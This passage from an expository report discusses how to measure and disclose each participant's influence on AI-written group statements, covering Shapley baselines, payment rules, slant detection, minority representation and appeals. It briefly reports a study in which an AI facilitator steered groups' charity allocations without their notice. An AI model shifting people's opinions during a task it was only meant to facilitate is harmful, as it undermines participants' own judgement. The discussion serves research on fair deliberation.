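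Experiments don't show that one baseline is best either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of their eight versions of Shapley credits did best on every measure. One of their tests removes inputs in order of credit and measures how quickly the model's confidence in its prediction falls. The version with a fixed baseline of zero did best on this test, but people found it the most confusing.

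An organiser also can't choose a baseline on repeatability alone, because a baseline can consistently measure the wrong thing. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same predictions from the same model, using a new sample of 100 reference cases each time. For one rejected loan applicant, two runs had none of their top three factors in common. Condensing the reference data into a few typical cases made the runs agree more, but the resulting credits could be far from those calculated with the full data.

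Some baselines are still clearly wrong for a given purpose. A refusal, for example, is a poor measure of the prior. For a public deliberation, the best default is probably to report the generic-prompt and random-opinion results side by side, each labelled with the question it answers. Readers may mistake the gap between them for measurement error, but averaging the two would be worse, because the average wouldn't answer either question.

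### Paying contributors

Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose this rule for dividing the revenue from a summary:

paymentᵢ = β · r · φᵢ / Σφⱼ

Here r is the revenue, β is the fraction the platform pays out, and φᵢ is contributor i's Shapley value. Because the rule divides by the sum of the credits, the baseline can't change the total the platform pays, but it does change how much each contributor gets. If A, B and C share $600, a value fixed at zero gives them $260, $170 and $170. The generic prompt gives them $300, $150 and $150, and random opinions give them $360, $0 and $240.

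The paper also compares simpler rules with Shapley values. Dividing the money equally gave payments that differed from the Shapley ones by more than 150% on average, and weighting reviews by their relevance gave a difference of more than 30%. The simpler rules are therefore poor approximations of Shapley values, but these differences don't measure how unfair the rules are, because the Shapley values themselves depend on setting the empty set's value to zero.

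Ye and Yoganarasimhan's method deliberately gives less credit to people who repeat what others wrote, to encourage new contributions. This suits product reviews, where a tenth report of fast shipping is of little use. It is a bad incentive in a deliberation, where it matters how many people hold a view. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that a platform could drop any document with negative credit, but an organiser could hardly exclude a citizen for that reason. Members of a citizens' jury should normally get equal pay for their time, which requires no attribution.

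### Detecting a model's slant

A slant is a property of the model, so the generic prompt is the natural baseline for finding it. Finding it also requires comparing the output with what people write. *DOCKET* (2026) makes this comparison for public comments on proposed US regulations. Procedural claims made up 60% of the claims in the models' comments but 16% of those in people's comments. Claims based on personal experience almost disappeared from the models' comments, making up 0.8% of the claims.

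An organiser could use such a difference to estimate how much of a group's statement came from the prior. Suppose 16% of the claims in participants' opinions are procedural, compared with 60% in the generic-prompt baseline and 30% in the final statement. If the final statement is a mixture of the opinions and the baseline, the model's weight is (30 − 16)/(60 − 16), or about 32%. The estimate would be too high if the aggregator favoured procedural claims because people on both sides could accept them.

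Comparing texts can't detect a slant that has already changed what people say. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities, some with an AI facilitator. The facilitator had no significant effect on how far the groups agreed, but it changed how they divided the money. In one study, groups with a Gemini 2.5 facilitator gave relatively more to an animal welfare charity than groups without one. The paper suggests that even a simple task such as summarising the discussion can steer a group. A baseline generated afterwards would include the shifted opinions as if they were the participants' own, so the organiser would need some groups to deliberate without the model.

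### Being heard without having influence

Influence is the difference between a statement produced with a person's opinion and one produced without it. Representation is how well a single statement fits a person's view. Someone with a common view may find it fully expressed in a text that would have been the same without them.

The opinion aggregation study *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* separates representation from influence by design. For each of ten questions, five models summarised opinions from a pool of 300 people, producing 750 summaries in total. The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people. Each wrote their own opinion on the question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. None of these raters' opinions had gone into the summaries, so they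 could judge whether a summary represented them without having influenced it.

The researchers used the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's ratings. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same test. The predictions are accurate enough for comparing averages over many people, but not for overruling one person who says that a summary misrepresents them.

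To test how well summaries represent minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined minorities in two ways, by asking participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US and by having a program pick out the opinions with the most unusual content. DeliberationJudge scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

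| How the researchers chose the minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own judgement | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual content | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

The gap is the majority's score minus the minority's. One point on the original five-point rating corresponds to 0.125 on this scale, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point and the average gap for unusual opinions on tariffs is about a quarter of a point. These gaps are modest, but the minorities' smaller size is unlikely to explain them, because the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 when the researchers picked groups of the same size at random.

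The two definitions mostly identified different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One participant who felt in the minority had written that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, as many others had. Another made the unusual argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority. An organiser therefore can't assume that people who complain of being ignored have rare opinions, or that people with rare opinions will complain.

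The scores don't measure whether the group's opinions improved the summary. To check, a researcher could also score the generic-prompt baseline against each person's opinion. If B scores 0.60 on both texts, the model's default answer already suited B, who was represented without needing any influence. If a dissenter scores 0.40 on both, the deliberation did nothing to represent them, and this case most needs attention. If the dissenter's score rises from 0.40 on the baseline to 0.55 on the summary, that is an improvement, though another participant may have made the point that caused it.

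Organisers can check representation for groups too. Zaghouani proposes sorting opinions into clusters and finding the clause in the statement that best matches each one. The method flags a cluster for review if its best match has a similarity below 0.7, though Zaghouani says organisers should adjust this threshold to fit human judgements. In the paper's invented example, 12 of 200 participants want better disability access to transport. Their best match has a similarity of only 0.52, because the draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles. A model could easily write a phrase like "inclusive design" by default, so even a higher similarity wouldn't prove that anyone had listened to the group.

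To measure a group's influence, the organiser should remove all its members together, because their separate leave-one-out effects may all be zero. The measure for a group G is v(N) − v(N∖G), which requires evaluating only one extra coalition.

### Answering one person's complaint

The right test depends on the complaint. If B says the statement leaves out their main point, no baseline is relevant, and the organiser should read the statement and B's opinion. If B says the model would have written the statement anyway, the generic prompt is the right comparison. If B says taking part made no difference, the organiser can remove B's opinion and run the aggregator again several times. If this has little effect, random opinions help explain why by showing whether other people would have made the same point. Zaghouani estimates that such removal tests add 50% to 60% to the cost of tracing sources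 by similarity alone.

B might instead suspect that the aggregator gave more weight to opinions higher up the list. The organiser can test this by shuffling the opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research showing that summaries are sensitive to the order of opinions, but the opinion-aggregation study found no meaningful effect.

All these tests measure the influence of the submitted text, which may not be the participant's own work. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone can infer from the text alone. Suppose A's opinion is credited with three claims. A's own contribution is 3 if A wrote the opinion unaided and 0 if A pasted it from a chatbot without adding anything. Any single estimate must be wrong by at least 1.5 in one of these cases. A better model can't reduce that error, but drafts or editing records could. Amin and colleagues therefore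 argue that scores based only on the final record shouldn't decide a case about an individual, and that people should be able to appeal.

### How an operator could choose a flattering baseline

An operator who wants to advertise a statement as the work of its participants can easily do so by using blank slots that produce a refusal. A refusal gives a baseline share of 0%, compared with 40% for the generic prompt in the invented example. A prompt that fails only some of the time is enough. In the earlier illustration, the model refused in 12 of 20 runs, so an operator who stores one run but can try three times has a 94% chance of getting at least one refusal.

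The operator could get similar effects from less obvious choices, such as switching to a model that more often asks for missing opinions, imposing a tight word limit on the baseline statement alone, leaving the question out of the baseline, or drawing strangers who have little in common with the participants. An operator who pays contributors for each claim they add has the opposite incentive, because a strong baseline would save money.

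Ye and Yoganarasimhan point out that contributors can't directly manipulate their credits because the platform controls both the summaries and the scores. That control also lets the platform manipulate the credits.

As the main protection, the operator should commit to the exact baseline prompt, model version, pool of strangers, number of draws and treatment of refusals before any opinions arrive. Fixing the number of draws prevents the operator from stopping as soon as the average looks good. It doesn't make the result precise, so the operator should also report how much the results vary between draws.

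Publishing everything in advance could help participants game the system, for example by avoiding the most common views in the pool. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that platforms often keep such details secret for this reason. An operator could instead deposit the pool and the random seeds with an independent body before the deliberation opens and publish them when it closes.

Advance commitment doesn't stop an operator from trying several baselines in private and then committing to the most flattering one. Requiring at least one baseline to contain a real answer to the question would limit this. Publishing the baseline texts would also help, because readers can recognise a refusal when they read it but not when they see only "baseline share: 0%".

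### Disclosure and appeal

These choices can be disclosed in a Democratic System Card, a template for describing and assessing collective decision systems. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) introduces the template and includes a partly completed card for the Habermas Machine. That card describes the process as moderately legible, but the system's weighting of opinions as hard for outsiders to audit. It also mentions that biases in the language model could affect the process, but doesn't estimate the model's share of a statement.

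One question in the template is whether people can access, understand and verify the "reasons and inputs feeding into decisions". An organiser could answer with the baseline prompts, the model version, the pool, the number of draws and a link to the baseline texts. The full template also has an entry for accountability, which the Habermas Machine's card leaves out. The organiser could use it to name the person or body that hears appeals. The model's share varies from one question to another, so a single card wouldn't be enough, and each deliberation would need its own results attached.

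Participants need something much shorter. B, whose common view earned no credit against random opinions, might receive this:

> The group's statement makes ten claims. To estimate your influence, we compared it with statements the same AI model wrote without your group. When we gave the model only the question, it made four of the ten claims, and your credit is 1.5 of the remaining six. When we gave it opinions from people in other groups, it made five of the ten, and your credit is zero because people in those groups often made the same points as you. Your measured influence therefore ranges from 0 to 1.5 claims. A low figure does not mean that the model ignored you. Both of your points are in the statement, in the second and seventh claims. If you think the statement leaves out or misdescribes your view, you can tell us before the group votes on it. Someone who did not run this deliberation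 will read your objection and reply.

The notice gives claims rather than percentages of the participants' total, because B's percentage would also change with A's and C's credit. It keeps the representation check separate from the credits so that a low credit doesn't look like an omission.

Zaghouani describes a possible appeal process in which participants can challenge up to three clauses per round, explaining each objection in up to 100 words. People from under-represented groups get extra challenges. The system offers two or three new wordings, with a target response time of four hours, and human facilitators handle any remaining disputes. The limits would need testing, but offering to change the text is sensible because recalculating credit does not help a participant whose view is missing from it.

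Zaghouani also warns that organisers could show only the attributions that suit them. Even a complete notice may reassure people more than it informs them, as Shapley explanations did in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. Before sending the notice to everyone, an organiser could show it to a few participants and ask them whether a credit of zero means the model ignored B's opinion.
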